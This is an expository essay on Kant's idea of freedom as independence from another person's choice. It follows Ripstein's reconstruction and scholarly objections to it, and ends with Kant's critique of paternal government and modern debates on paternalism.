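# Kantian freedom as independence from another person's choice

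## What Kant meant by right, choice and freedom

In the 1790s, Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) published a theory of law and government based on one idea of freedom. In this sense, a person is free when no one else decides what purposes their body, abilities and property will serve. Kant held that everyone is born with a right to this freedom and with no other right. He thought the state exists to secure this freedom, not to make people happy. Arthur Ripstein's *Force and Freedom* (2009) rebuilt the theory as a complete political philosophy and has become one of the most influential readings of it.

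### The texts

Kant sets out the theory mainly in the *Doctrine of Right*, published in January 1797. A companion volume on ethics, the *Doctrine of Virtue*, followed in August, and the two then came out together as *The Metaphysics of Morals*. Three earlier essays are also relevant. "What is Enlightenment?" (1784) is about why people let others do their thinking. In a section of "Theory and Practice" (1793), Kant first published a version of his political theory and attacked paternal government. He subtitled the section "Against Hobbes", as Guyer notes in *The Moral Foundation of Right* (2024). "Toward Perpetual Peace" (1795) is written as a mock treaty and deals mainly with relations between states. By 1797 Kant had lectured on natural right a dozen times, and a student's notes from 1784 already contain nearly the same definition of right as the *Doctrine of Right*.

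Scholars cite Kant by the volume and page of the German collected edition that the Prussian Academy of Sciences began publishing in 1900, so 6:237 means volume 6, page 237. The standard Cambridge translations include these numbers. According to the online guide Kant in the Classroom, the *Doctrine of Right* runs from 6:205 to 6:355, the *Doctrine of Virtue* from 6:373 to 6:493, and "What is Enlightenment?" from 8:35 to 8:42.

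Kant's word for "right" is *Recht*, which has no good English equivalent. "Law" is a poor translation, Guyer explains, because Kant has a separate word for law (*Gesetz*) and because actual states pass laws that are not right. "Justice" is too broad, since people call things unjust that no court could remedy. "Right" without an article therefore means the whole body of obligations that others may enforce, and "a right" means one of them.

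### Inner freedom, outer freedom and what others may enforce

Kant illustrates right with a person who buys goods to trade. She could be, for example, a shopkeeper who buys flour on credit from a miller to resell.

Suppose she drinks away each week's takings, knows she shouldn't, and can't stop. She lacks what Kant calls inner freedom, or mastery over one's own inclinations. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, an older English translation of the *Doctrine of Virtue*, Kant makes inner freedom the subject of ethics and describes virtue as the strength to resist inclinations that stand in the way of duty. But she may still have outer freedom, because nobody else decides what she does with the takings. A serf with strong self-control would have inner freedom but lack outer freedom.

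Neither of these is free will in the metaphysical sense. Outer freedom depends on whether other people determine what someone does, whether or not the laws of nature also determine it. Scholars disagree somewhat about how closely it is connected to metaphysical free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* connects them fairly closely. On its reading, Kant assumed that human choice is also metaphysically free, which is why freedom can belong to everyone. Guyer thinks the doctrine of right needs only the ability to set and pursue ends (purposes) without domination by others. His view seems better for political use, because the truth of determinism doesn't seem to affect whether the miller may run the shopkeeper's shop for her.

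Ethics and right differ in a similar way. In *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant says that every moral law requires an action and attaches a motive to it. Under an ethical law, people must act because it is their duty, while under a law of right they may act from any motive, including fear. If the shopkeeper pays for her flour only because she fears the bailiff, she has done everything right requires, but ethics also requires that she would pay even if nobody could make her. The same duty can therefore belong to both right and ethics, and Kant says explicitly that keeping a contract does. Other duties, such as kindness and self-improvement, belong only to ethics, and nobody may enforce them.

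Kant's main argument that duties of kindness can't be enforced is about ends. Other people can force me to do things that serve their ends, but they can't force me to make those ends mine, because only I can adopt an end for myself (6:381). A court can make the shopkeeper hand over the money, but it can't make her care about the miller. This is a good argument, but it covers only motives and ends, and giving bread to a beggar is an outward act that somebody could compel. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives, is that a duty of kindness leaves the giver latitude over when and how much to give, so there is no particular gift to enforce. Kant also drew the boundary between right and ethics in several other ways, and some scholars doubt that these are all consistent.

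Right is also narrower than fairness. Suppose the coinage loses half its value between the delivery of the flour and the day of payment. The miller has a grievance. Kant discusses a servant with the same complaint about a year's wages, and he does not dismiss it. But the contract was for a fixed sum, and a judge has no definite basis for awarding more, so the miller can appeal to equity but cannot compel further payment.

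### Three conditions

At 6:230 Kant sets out what right is concerned with, and he excludes a surprising amount. He does this before he gives any rule about what is right or wrong.

Right concerns outward dealings between persons, where one person's actions can affect another. Suppose a shopkeeper loathes a miller and longs to cheat him. In *The Science of Right* (the *Doctrine of Right* under its old English title), Kant says the miller is still free as long as she does not interfere with what is his, however little she cares about his freedom. The word "affect" alone would cover every kindness and every remote side effect. John Stuart Mill's later principle, that the law should concern itself only with harm to others, is narrower. Kant limits the scope of right through the conditions that follow.

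Right concerns the other person's choice, not their wish. Kant distinguishes the two by means (6:213). A person chooses something when they pursue it aware that their own action can bring it about. Without that awareness, they only wish for it. Suppose a shopkeeper wishes flour were cheaper, but the miller will not lower his price. He may be hard-hearted, particularly if she is poor, but he has left her just as able as before to use what she has. If he sells her ten sacks and then takes two of them back at night, he has interfered with something she had the means to do. Ripstein builds his whole account of wronging someone on this distinction.

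The last condition is that right concerns the form of a dealing, not its purpose. Kant's own example is trade. Whether the buyer made a profit on the goods is irrelevant to a question of right, and so is whether the miller wants the money for his daughter's wedding or for cards. Right depends on whether each freely agreed. A bad bargain is therefore not a wrong, and a benefit doesn't excuse one. Kant's hostility to benevolent control begins with this second point. If the miller has the buyer's shopfront repainted one night without asking, he has wronged her even if trade picks up, because how her shop looks was hers to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case, improving someone's property without permission, and contrasts it with putting money in a fund for the person to draw on as they like.

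### The universal principle, and why force can be consistent with freedom

According to Kant's universal principle of right, an action is right if it leaves room for everyone else's freedom under a universal law, meaning a law that holds for everybody on the same terms. An action is also right if its maxim, the rule on which the person acts, leaves everyone's choice free in that way. Selling flour meets this standard, but taking payment and keeping the flour does not, because the seller then controls the buyer's money on terms the seller would never have to accept in return. People only have to act within the principle and need not make it their motive.

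Now suppose the shopkeeper doesn't pay. The miller goes to court, and an officer takes the money from her till. This is force, and it stops her doing something she wants to do, so Kant, whose theory is founded on freedom, has to explain why it is permissible. He argues (6:231) that a wrong hinders freedom that could have coexisted with everyone else's. Force also hinders freedom, but force against a wrong hinders only that hindrance, and whatever removes an obstacle to something promotes it. The officer's seizure is therefore consistent with freedom under universal laws. Kant even says that a right and the permission to compel are the same thing. A creditor's right means that he may have the debtor made to pay, and that this is compatible with everyone's freedom, including hers. It doesn't mean that he can bring her to feel that reason obliges her to pay.

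Kant thought the permission to enforce rights followed from the principle of contradiction alone. Guyer accepts the conclusion but thinks logic alone can't establish it, because someone still has to show that coercion can leave everybody free, including the person coerced. He suggests that where laws and penalties are public, a would-be offender can always keep his freedom by not offending. That is true, but a robber who announces what will happen to people who refuse him also leaves them a way to avoid harm. An officer who makes a shopkeeper hand over money differs from the robber because the shopkeeper had no right to keep it and the robber's victim did, and that difference exists before anyone uses force. The argument therefore establishes that rights carry a permission to enforce them, but not which rights there are or who may do the enforcing, a role Kant thinks only a state can fill.

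Another defence is that the coerced person loses just as much freedom as the victim regains, so the total stays the same. Kant doesn't need this calculation, and it isn't clear how anyone would do it.

### The one innate right

People have to acquire some rights, as the shopkeeper acquired her right to the flour by buying it. An innate right needs no such act, and at 6:237 Kant says the only one is freedom, meaning "independence from being constrained by another's choice", so far as it can coexist with the freedom of every other person under a universal law. Everyone has it "by virtue of his humanity", and by humanity Kant means the capacity to set oneself ends. Guyer argues that the whole theory rests on this passage. The universal principle is so far only a definition, and Kant believed that definitions alone never bind anybody. On this reading, the principle binds because everyone must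 respect every other person's capacity to set ends.

Kant then insists that the one right already contains several things, and that these are not further rights.

- Equality: others may not bind a person to more than that person may bind them to in return. The miller can hold the shopkeeper to their bargain, and she can hold him to it. No one is born with a standing power to set her prices.
- Being one's own master (*sui iuris*, in the lawyers' Latin), which Kant presents as another side of the same equality.
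- Being beyond reproach: until someone does something that affects the rights of others, they have done no wrong. If the miller demands payment for a delivery that the shopkeeper says never came, he must prove it. Kant says he listed these features separately with such disputes in mind. Guyer finds more in this one than a rule about proof, namely that nobody may restrict a person's freedom until that person has done something to warrant it.
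- Being free to do to others whatever takes nothing from them, and in particular to tell them things, "whether what [one] says is true and sincere or untrue and insincere", since it is up to them whether to believe it.

The last item is surprising because Kant is famously severe about lying, but that severity belongs to his ethics. As a matter of right, the miller may boast that his flour is the best in the province, but he may not falsely claim that the shopkeeper signed a contract, because that lie is a way of taking her money. On Guyer's strict reading, the permission holds only as long as listeners really are free to make up their own minds, and it does not cover manipulation or fraud.

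An essay in Brecher and Hirsch's *Law and Morality in Kant's Political Theory* (2025) separates two things that scholars call outer freedom. One is the capacity to direct one's choice at things outside one's own mind, such as sacks of flour. The other is the independence that Kant names in the innate right, which is a standard for how one person's choices may bear on another's. If the shopkeeper breaks her leg, her capacity shrinks, but she remains independent because nobody has started deciding for her. The distinction matters because much of the argument about Kantian freedom shifts from one meaning to the other.

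The same essay makes a more doubtful proposal about the word "constrained". It reads the innate right as protection against other people placing us under obligations, rather than against force in general. An owner places everyone else under such an obligation by saying "this is mine". Kant's German allows this reading, and it fits his account of property well. But a mugger places no one under an obligation, so the reading leaves mugging outside the innate right. This is a serious objection, because mugging is a very clear case of one person's choice overriding another's.

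Kant applied the idea unevenly. In "Theory and Practice" he adds a further kind of independence, that of the citizen, using a different German word (*Selbständigkeit*, closer to "self-sufficiency"). He denies it to women and to anyone who depends on another for a living. Both groups keep their freedom and their equality before the law but cannot vote. He required that economically dependent people be able to work their way up to full citizenship, but he called the exclusion of women natural.

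### Ripstein's book

Political philosophers often take general moral principles and apply them to the circumstances that make government necessary. Ripstein's examples are Mill, who defends liberal institutions by their consequences, and John Locke, who derives them from rights people held before there was any government. Ripstein thinks Kant instead starts from right as a subject with its own basic idea. In his review of Ripstein's *Force and Freedom*, Wood recalls the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer telling him nearly forty years earlier that Kant studies badly lacked a book of this kind, and concludes that Ripstein had written it.

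Wood also rejected Ripstein's treatment of punishment and of international right, and he could make no sense of the appendix on how right relates to the categorical imperative. That imperative, the supreme principle of Kant's ethics, requires people to act only on maxims they could will as universal law. Ripstein says in the appendix both that the principle of right follows from the imperative and that it extends the imperative without being derived from it. The wider dispute is still open. Wood thinks right does not depend on the categorical imperative, and Guyer thinks right is the enforceable part of morality. If Wood is correct, a person can accept Kant's politics without accepting his ethics, whereas on Guyer's view any problem with the ethics is also a problem for the politics. Ripstein's own argument relies mostly on Kant's phrase about being one's own master, which Kant mentions almost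 in passing.

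## The Kantian position: each person their own master

Ripstein builds on Kant's phrase about being one's own master because it describes a person's relation to other people. In *Force and Freedom* he says you are independent when you, and nobody else, choose the ends that your means will serve. Your means are your body, your abilities, your property and whatever others owe you under contracts. Ripstein also calls this capacity to choose ends "purposiveness", to distinguish it from success in any particular purpose.

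### Why the number of options doesn't matter

A slave whose kind master lets him choose his work, lodgings and friends may have more options than a free labourer in a poor village. Ripstein argues in *Authority and Coercion* that this slave is still as unfree as any other, because all his choices remain at the master's discretion. The labourer's choices may be few and miserable, but nobody is entitled to make them for him. In *The Right to Freedom*, Love (2025) describes a patient who has only one promising treatment but still makes an important free choice in accepting it. Her illness has narrowed her options without putting anyone in charge of her.

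This is also Ripstein's answer to an old objection, which he traces to the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge and the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. If freedom means doing what you want without hindrance, a law against assault takes freedom from the attacker to protect the victim's. Someone then has to decide which freedom matters more, and freedom itself provides no standard for that. On Ripstein's definition, the law takes no freedom from the attacker, because the use of another person's body was never among his means. Ekow Yankah, who reviewed the book for the online law journal Jotwell in 2010, thinks any parent would say the same to a child who protests that he can't have his little sister's toy. Love concludes that a state should secure independence for everyone, which may take more government activity or less, and that it has no reason to maximise independence or to trade one person's against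 another's.

The definition works only if a person's body already belongs to them. Hasan notes in *The Body in Kant's Doctrine of Right* (2023) that Kant never says this outright, but Kant does say that touching someone without consent, or seizing what they hold, wrongs them because of their right with regard to themselves. More generally, if anyone could use your hands, they could also use whatever was in them, and nothing could belong to you. Your powers are yours however you acquired them. Ripstein remarks that even if you owe your strength to a personal trainer, it belongs to you and not the trainer.

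In a later book, *Private Wrongs* (2016), Ripstein restates the idea in terms of authority, saying that no person is in charge of another and that you decide what others may do with your body and property. Gardner replies in *Ripstein on Private Authority* that people are in charge of each other all the time, as a chef is in charge of a sous-chef while they make the starters. Ripstein can accept this, since the chef's authority comes from an agreement and ends when the starters are made.

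Gardner also asks why your say-so should count when you use it stupidly, for instance to have a giant squid tattooed across your face. Gardner defends wide authority over property roughly as people defend democracy, on the ground that owners will do wasteful and cruel things, but there will be less waste and cruelty than under other systems. This would justify much of the same law as Ripstein's theory, for a different reason. On Ripstein's view, it is irrelevant whether a committee of experts would manage people's money or bodies better than they do themselves. Gardner's argument would start to favour the committee if it did, though Gardner adds that acting freely sometimes matters more than acting wisely.

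### Damaging and usurping

Ripstein thinks there are only two ways to violate someone's independence. One is to damage or confine their means so that they can't use them. Someone who handcuffs a pianist or breaks her fingers takes away her ability to choose to play. The other is to usurp their means by using them for an end their owner has not chosen. Ripstein's example is a dentist who secretly applies fluoride to the teeth of a patient who campaigns against fluoridation. The patient's teeth may be better for it, but the dentist has made a decision that belonged to the patient.

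Ripstein argues that this list is complete because a person can only set ends or pursue them. Others can hinder the pursuit by taking away or withholding means, and they can interfere with the setting by making the person serve ends that aren't theirs. A broken contract seems to be neither damage nor usurpation, and in *Authority and Coercion* Ripstein lists it as a separate wrong, but he explains it as a way of depriving someone of a means. Once the miller has sold the shopkeeper ten sacks of flour, she can already count on his delivery when making plans. If he doesn't deliver, he has deprived her of that means, much as a thief would.

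Usurpation does not require harm. In Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), a stranger lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves without a trace. You weren't using the bed, and you never find out. He has still wronged you, because he used your bed for a purpose of his own that you had no part in choosing. In *Authority and Coercion*, the intruder brings his own food, eats dinner at your table and cleans up afterwards. In another example from that paper, someone ties a balloon to your toe while you sleep and removes it before you wake.

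Ripstein uses these cases against Mill's harm principle. Mill also wrote that individuals are sovereign over their own bodies and minds, and Ripstein argues that anyone who believes this has to give up the harm principle. A follower of Mill could reply that a law against trespass prevents harm even when a particular trespass does none, because people would worry if strangers could come in whenever the house was empty. That may be a good reason to have the law, but it's a strange explanation of what was wrong with the nap, because it makes the wrong depend on the anxieties of people who never heard of it. And those people would be anxious mainly because they already think nobody else may use their beds.

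Hart imagined creatures with armour like giant land crabs', who could draw their food from the air. He thought they would have no law against battery or murder and not much law of property. Ripstein replies that these creatures might seldom bother to trespass on each other, but it would be a wrong when they did.

The account does less well with people who can't set ends. The obvious objection to hitting a newborn baby is that it hurts the baby, who has no plans for its limbs that the blow could disrupt. A Kantian can truthfully say that the baby's body is not there for anyone else to use or damage, but this leaves out the pain.

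### Changing the world in which others choose

Almost everything people do affects somebody, so Ripstein must also say which effects are not wrongs. In his best-known example, you mean to make pancakes, but another customer buys the last carton of milk in the shop. Your plan fails, but you still have your money and your frying pan, and you still decide what to do with them. The other customer has only changed the circumstances in which you decide. Ripstein says the same about people who stand where you had hoped to stand, refuse to work with you, or bring out a product that competes with yours.

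In another of Ripstein's examples, a neighbour takes down their own fence and exposes your land to the wind. The wind might ruin a crop, whereas the nap did you no harm, yet Ripstein counts only the nap as a wrong. His reason is that you benefited from the fence but never had a right to it, so your neighbour did not have to keep it standing for your sake. This will seem perverse to anyone who thinks the law should depend on how badly things go for people.

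Similarly, a right to find milk on the shelf would be a right to have other customers leave it there. Yankah argues in Jotwell that no one is owed success, because guaranteeing it would mean dominating other people.

### What consent can't do

Consent makes many things rightful that would otherwise be wrong. If you invite a guest to dinner and let him use your dishes, his use of them becomes one of your own ends, and he has usurped nothing. Many libertarians conclude that consent is the source of people's obligations to each other. Ripstein disagrees, because a lack of consent matters only where the act would be wrong without it, and another shopper doesn't need your consent to buy the last carton of milk.

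Consent also can't give one person possession of another; a contract gives only a specified use of the other's powers. If the shopkeeper hires a porter to carry sacks on Tuesdays, she has a right only to that work. At 6:283 Kant says that a contract by which one party gives up their whole freedom for the other's advantage is self-contradictory and therefore void. That party would cease to be a person, and only a person can have a duty to keep a contract.

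At 6:330 Kant rejects a contract in which a labourer agrees to do permissible work for wages and board, with no limit on the amount of work, even though it looks like ordinary employment. A master who may use a man's strength as he pleases may also use it up, and Kant points to the sugar islands, where planters worked enslaved Africans to death or despair. So people can hire themselves out only for work of a definite kind and amount.

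The argument from self-contradiction doesn't by itself show that people can't make themselves someone else's property. If you sell your last possession, the sale remains valid even though you have nothing left to sell. Similarly, someone might hand themselves over in a single act, after which the master would claim to own them without relying on any continuing promise. Kant needs a reason why a person can't be transferred at all, and his theory contains one. You acquire a possession by one act and can part with it by another, but you are your own master because you can set ends for yourself, and signing a paper doesn't remove that capacity. A master would therefore be claiming to own someone who still had everything that gives people a right not to be owned.

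Kant also makes this a duty, which he calls rightful honour (6:236). People must assert their worth in dealing with others and not make themselves a mere means for them. This duty is odd in a theory of what people may force each other to do, since nobody may force the labourer to stand up for himself. It mainly affects the other party, because the labourer had no authority to make himself a mere means, and so his attempt gave the master no right over him. Ripstein connects this passage with the innate right and says that Kant starts, in an important sense, from the wrongfulness of slavery.

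Kant applied the idea less fully than one might expect. In the passage where he rules out contracts of servitude, he says that the head of a household may fetch back a servant who runs away. At 6:330 he also allows that a criminal can lose the dignity of a citizen and become a tool of the state or of another citizen. Ripstein sets aside Kant's treatment of marriage and servants in the article, partly to avoid what he calls "interpretive embarrassment".

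In some relationships one party can't consent. Children did not agree to be born, and small children can't negotiate with their parents. On Kant's view, parents have possession of their children but not the use of them. They may keep their children with them but may act only for the children's benefit. English common law at the time, by contrast, entitled parents to their minor children's services. Ripstein thinks a trustee is in the same position as a parent towards someone who can't agree to the trustee's decisions. Kant's complaint about paternal government is that it treats adults, too, as if they couldn't agree to its decisions.

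Ripstein also discusses a professor who asks a graduate student to house-sit and can the vegetables from the garden. The work does the student no harm, and a friend might do it as a favour. But if the student depends heavily on the professor's goodwill, the student's agreement may not be worth much, and the professor may simply be using the student.

### Whether a threat chooses for someone

A gunman tells someone to dance or be shot, and she dances. For Ripstein, this should be a clear case of usurping her powers, because the gunman decides what they will be used for. Wright (2022) argues in *Kantian Freedom as "Purposiveness"* that, on Kant's own principles, the gunman does not decide what her powers will be used for.

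Wright's objection relies on Kant's point that nobody can force another person to adopt an end. The dancer's end is to avoid being shot, and dancing is her means to it. She hasn't adopted the gunman's amusement as an end. Wright thinks Ripstein also can't say that the gunman chose her action, if not her end, because Kant holds that every action has an end and that having an end is always the agent's own free act. A prouder person might have refused to dance. Wright concludes that the threat is wrong because it wrongfully restricts the dancer's options. Ripstein can't easily accept this diagnosis, since he denies that narrowing someone's options, as the customer who bought the milk did, is a wrong in itself.

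The objection is a good one against some of Ripstein's wording. He often says that a wrongdoer "chooses for" the victim, which suggests that the wrongdoer takes over the victim's mind. But his account doesn't need this. In *Authority and Coercion*, he describes the wrong of use as forcing someone to act for an end that she does not share. The dancer fits that description because she never adopts the gunman's end. The man who napped in your bed didn't make you adopt his end either. He and the gunman are alike in that each used something whose owner had not made it available. Love still describes threats as usurping control of other people's decisions, and Wright could make the same objection to that. It would be safer to say only that other people must leave your means for you to use, without mentioning decisions.

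It is harder to distinguish a threat from an offer. A theatre manager who pays the dancer also gets her to dance for his purposes, and if she is poor she may feel she has little choice. He differs from the gunman in what he proposes to give her. The manager offers money that is his to keep or hand over, while the gunman offers to spare her life, which he had no right to take. So we must know what people are entitled to before we can tell threats from offers. Wright's own proposal also depends on entitlements, because a threat and a refusal to sell both restrict options, and only the word "wrongfully" separates them.

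Blackmail is awkward for any view of this kind. Suppose a man knows a true and damaging secret about a woman and offers to keep quiet for a fee. Kant holds that people may tell each other what they like so long as it takes nothing from anyone. If the man may therefore publish the secret, he seems to be charging for a service. The victim would say that he is using her fear to get her money. A defender of the blackmailer might reply that the man isn't required to keep her secrets for nothing, and it isn't obvious how the idea of independence answers that reply.

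### Whether the line holds

Andrea Sangiovanni argues more broadly that the idea of independence can't by itself support a distinction central to Ripstein's theory. Ripstein distinguishes subjecting another person's will to one's own choice from merely changing the context in which that person chooses, and as a rule the state may forbid only the first kind of act. The distinction has to sort touching, persuading, coaxing, enchanting, manipulating and telling selected parts of the truth, all of which people may use to get others to serve their interests.

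A salesman might sit with a lonely widower for three hours, let him talk about his wife, and leave with a signed order for a new kitchen, having told no lies and touched nothing. It would be accurate to say that he used the widower's loneliness to get at his savings, and also that he provided company and then made an offer. To choose between these descriptions, we'd need a view about how much pressure people may put on each other, and the definition of independence doesn't contain one.

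Wright finds the same difficulty in the milk case. Ripstein says that the other customer made your money useless for a purpose you "would have set". But you had already set it, and it was a choice rather than a wish, because you had the money, the shop had the milk, and you were on your way there. Once the other customer has paid, you can no longer use your money to get milk there that evening. If the answer is that you can go to another shop, then perhaps your aim was only to get milk somewhere, and nobody has frustrated it. Either way, Wright argues, Ripstein has not shown that a purchase can defeat your purpose without changing your ability to use your means for your ends.

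Wright thinks the example seems easy because readers assume that you had no claim to the milk. If the shop were the only place you could reach that sells fresh food, you might have a claim to find milk there, and the other customer might have wronged you by buying the last of it. So the judgement depends on a prior view of who is entitled to what. This dependence leads Valentini, in *Kant, Ripstein, and the Circle of Freedom*, and others to charge the Kantian position with circularity.

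In *Form and Matter in Kantian Political Philosophy* (2012), Ripstein argues that Valentini and Sangiovanni have misunderstood what a Kantian right is, and that such rights are partly indeterminate but not circular. On his view, the idea of independence establishes that the question is whether someone has used or damaged what belongs to another. It doesn't settle the answer in every case, and Kant never expected it to, because he leaves that to public law.

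The reply is strongest where it concerns the body. A person's claim to their own body doesn't depend on a prior distribution of property, and Wright accepts that starting with the body may partly limit the circularity. But the body's boundaries still need some settling. As Ripstein points out, legal systems have to decide whether frightening someone into a fall counts as battery. The dentist and the gunman violate any boundary that respects people's control over their own bodies. It is unclear whether the salesman does, or a customer who buys up the only fresh food in the district. Sangiovanni seems to be right about such cases, since Ripstein's reply leaves them to legislators with little guidance.

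People's interests could help draw the line in some cases, but the nap would again be difficult to explain. The widower has a strong interest in not losing his savings to a man who has studied his weaknesses, and everyone has an interest in being able to buy food. The stranger who napped in your bed, however, did not set back any interest of yours, unless you have an interest simply in being the one who decides who sleeps there.

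## Why Kant called paternal government despotism

Someone can wrong you without harming you, as the stranger in your bed did, or even while doing you good, as the dentist did. Kant thought the same was true of governments. In "Theory and Practice" (8:290–291) he imagines a government founded on benevolence towards the people, like a father's towards his children. It treats its subjects as too immature to know what is good or bad for them. They must wait for the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy, and only his kindness makes him want them to be happy at all. Kant calls this paternal government and describes it as "the greatest conceivable despotism".

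Kant's alternative is patriotic government, which he requires even of a benevolent ruler. Under a patriotic government everyone, including the head of state, regards the country as the ground they came from and must pass on to their descendants. Each person may protect the country's rights through laws of the general will, but nobody may use the country as they please. The comparison with a family remains, but the land is now the parent and the ruler is one of the children. In the *Doctrine of Right* (6:316–317) Kant keeps this comparison and adds that a patriotic government also treats its subjects as citizens. Its laws respect their independence, so that none depends on another person's absolute will.

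### The argument

Suppose a prince notices that a shopkeeper works late every evening, and orders her to close at noon so that she'll get some rest. He gains nothing from the order. She is tired, and she might well be happier if she obeyed.

Kant starts from the claim that all people want happiness but disagree about what it is. Fahmy notes in *Kantian Perspectives* that Kant thinks nobody can even say consistently what they themselves want from it (4:418). The shopkeeper may want rest, or savings, or a reason to be out of the house. A legislator who sets out to make people happy therefore has no definite rule to follow and has to supply his own idea of happiness. Everybody does want some things, such as not to be ill. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant holds that no pure law can rest on a desire that everyone has, because it would only happen to be universal (5:25–26).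 People who all want to be healthy also differ over what they would give up for it.

Kant's argument rests mostly on freedom. Each person may seek happiness in their own way, provided they leave others the same freedom. If every shopkeeper in the country loved an afternoon nap, the prince would be correct to think naps made them happy, but he would still have no right to impose them. Force is permissible only against hindrances to freedom, and, as Guyer points out in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004), one person's idea of a good life doesn't directly hinder anyone else's freedom.

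The prince's order also uses the shopkeeper's powers for an end she didn't set. She is entitled to decide how to use her shop and her afternoons, but he has arranged them to suit his idea of how she should rest. On Ripstein's account, the prince has done the same thing as the dentist, but to a whole country.

Neither good intentions nor good results change this relation between ruler and subject. In the *Doctrine of Right* (6:318), Kant allows, citing Rousseau, that people may be happier in a state of nature or even under a despot. He goes further in a draft from 1795–97, which appears in *Drafts for Conflict of the Faculties* (2020), saying that subjects whose monarch cares for them as a shepherd cares for sheep are often completely satisfied, and that a wisely run absolute monarchy tends to provide such comforts better than a state led about by majorities. Mill's main argument against interference,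 unlike Kant's, would weaken if the public's judgement improved, because, as Fahmy reports it, Mill argued that the public would probably judge other people's good badly.

### Three meanings of despotism

Kant calls paternal government the greatest despotism because of how far the ruler's claim extends. Such a government, he says, suspends the entire freedom of its subjects and leaves them with no rights. A greedy prince who takes a third of the shopkeeper's flour wrongs her, but he need not deny that the rest is hers. A paternal prince claims to decide whatever bears on her happiness, and nearly everything does. If he lets her choose her own curtains, he does so because he thinks choosing them is good for her. This is a reasonable way to rank claims to power. But a prince who closes shops at noon is surely better to live under than one who hangs shopkeepers, and the word "greatest" makes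 it easy to confuse Kant's ranking with one based on how much subjects suffer.

Kant also uses "despotism" in two other senses, which the reference entry *Despotism* describes. In the *Anthropology* (7:330–331) it means law and force without freedom. Kant contrasts it with anarchy, which has law and freedom but no force, with barbarism, which has only force, and with a republic, which has all three. Varden argues in *Kant's Four Political Conditions* that "violence" would be a better translation than "force", because Kant glosses the German *Gewalt* with the Latin *violentia*. On either translation, a prince who hangs shopkeepers on a whim and follows no law is a barbarian rather than a despot, which makes Kant's ranking easier to accept.

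In the remaining sense, found in "Toward Perpetual Peace" (8:352) and the *Doctrine of Right* (6:316–317), a government is despotic if the executive makes the laws it carries out. The executive's job is to apply the will of the people, but if it writes the laws, it applies its own will instead.

Paternal rule and an executive that makes its own laws don't always go together. A parliament could order shops to close at noon for the shopkeepers' own good and leave a separate executive to enforce the order. A king could decree his own taxes to pay for a palace, with no thought for anyone's happiness. Both would rule by law and force without freedom, because the parliament stops shopkeepers from following their own ideas of a good life and the king subjects his people to one man's will. *Despotism* therefore conjectures that law and force without freedom is the root meaning of the term, and that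 Kant's other two definitions describe important varieties of it.

### What a government may do for its people

Kant does allow laws that make people better off. At 8:298 he accepts measures to increase wealth or population as a means of securing the rightful condition, especially against foreign enemies. His example is a restriction on imports that helps people develop livelihoods at home. A poor state might not survive an invasion, and then its citizens' rights would not be secure. He says the purpose is to preserve the commonwealth, not to make people happy against their will. He also endorses the old maxim that the public welfare is the supreme law, but by public welfare he means a constitution that guarantees everyone's freedom.

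The same import law may be permissible if it protects the state and despotic if the ruler passes it to make people happy. A Kantian can explain why purpose matters here when it is irrelevant in private dealings. A shopkeeper may spend her money on whatever she likes because it is hers, but the prince's powers aren't his own, and he holds them only to secure other people's rights. A more worrying problem is that Kant lets the head of state judge which measures the strength of the state requires. A prince who wants shopkeepers to rest for their own good could still justify the law by claiming that rest makes them better soldiers.

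Kant argues that because children never agreed to be born, their parents owe them care and an upbringing, and may direct them until they can support themselves (6:280–282). The parents' authority then ends without any contract, the grown children are their own masters, and the parents can't demand repayment for the upbringing. A paternal ruler, by contrast, did not bring his subjects into the world. They can already set ends for themselves, and he isn't preparing them to live without his direction.

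Some rulers claim to be preparing their subjects for freedom. Kant considers a related claim at the end of the section, that people are too unruly to be treated as their rights demand and that a superior power must control them by whatever works. He replies that a ruler who stops appealing to right has only force left, and that the people may then resort to force as well. His reply is a good warning to the ruler, but it doesn't show that the ruler is wrong about his subjects. Kant also says that you can benefit people only according to their own idea of happiness, but he makes an exception for young children and the insane (6:454). Defenders of paternalism can therefore ask how many adults are in a similar condition, and how much of the time.

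### A ruler who knows what you want

The prince guessed what would make the shopkeeper happy. A better-informed ruler might leave her goals alone and correct only how she pursues them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Why Paternalism Is Your Friend*, points out that people procrastinate and fail through inertia to act in their own interest, so their means sometimes don't promote their ends. The philosopher Sarah Conly, whose *Against Autonomy* (2013) is Fahmy's main target, concludes that the state may force people to do what they would want to do if fully informed and fully rational.

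Fahmy answers that people have authority over their means as well as their ends. Suppose a smoker wants to quit, and a friend secretly steals and destroys her cigarettes. Both want the smoker to quit, but the friend has replaced the smoker's judgement about how to do it with her own, and probably kept quiet because she expected the smoker to object. Kant says a person is not to be valued merely as a means even to their own ends (6:434–435), but the friend treats the smoker merely as a means to the smoker's own goal of quitting.

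Another reason is that a person who takes over your means also changes your ends, since, as Ripstein points out, setting an end involves taking up means to it. The smoker wants to be healthy, but she also wants to get through a bad month at work. She settles how much each matters to her by deciding when and how to quit, so a ruler who chooses the means settles that for her.

Cholbi, in *Kantian paternalism and suicide intervention*, proposes a more careful kind of paternalism, without attributing it to Kant. Others may interfere only if a person's reasoning is distorted, for instance by a mental disorder, and the action would set back ends that are central to that person's life. Nobody may take your wallet in the morning to make sure you can still afford the salmon salad you want for lunch, because that lunch isn't central to your life. Nor may anyone interfere if you simply chose badly,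 with a sound mind and the information you needed. Cholbi thinks people choose badly so often that letting others correct them would leave them hardly any freedom.

Fahmy regards Cholbi's position as consistent with the Kantian objection, which protects competent adults. *What is wrong with anti-paternalism* (Sládeček, 2024) also defends the argument from autonomy against the charge that it permits too much, because the argument allows only weak interventions within a strictly limited scope. But Cholbi counts weakness of will among the distortions, and weakness of will is at least about as common as bad judgement. Nearly every smoker who has tried to quit and failed has shown it. A Kantian would have to exclude weakness of will to keep the exception narrow. The exception would then cover people who are delirious or psychotic, whom Kant had more or less excepted already.

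Fahmy also argues that people develop judgement by living with the results of their own choices. Conly replies that a smoker who learns this lesson from a diagnosis of lung cancer learns it too late. Fahmy answers that a mistake may be worth the harm it does, even late in life, if it makes someone a better person. This is hard to believe of a smoker who dies at fifty. The argument is also awkward for a Kantian government, because leaving people free in order to improve them is another way of deciding what is good for them.

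### Laws against harming yourself

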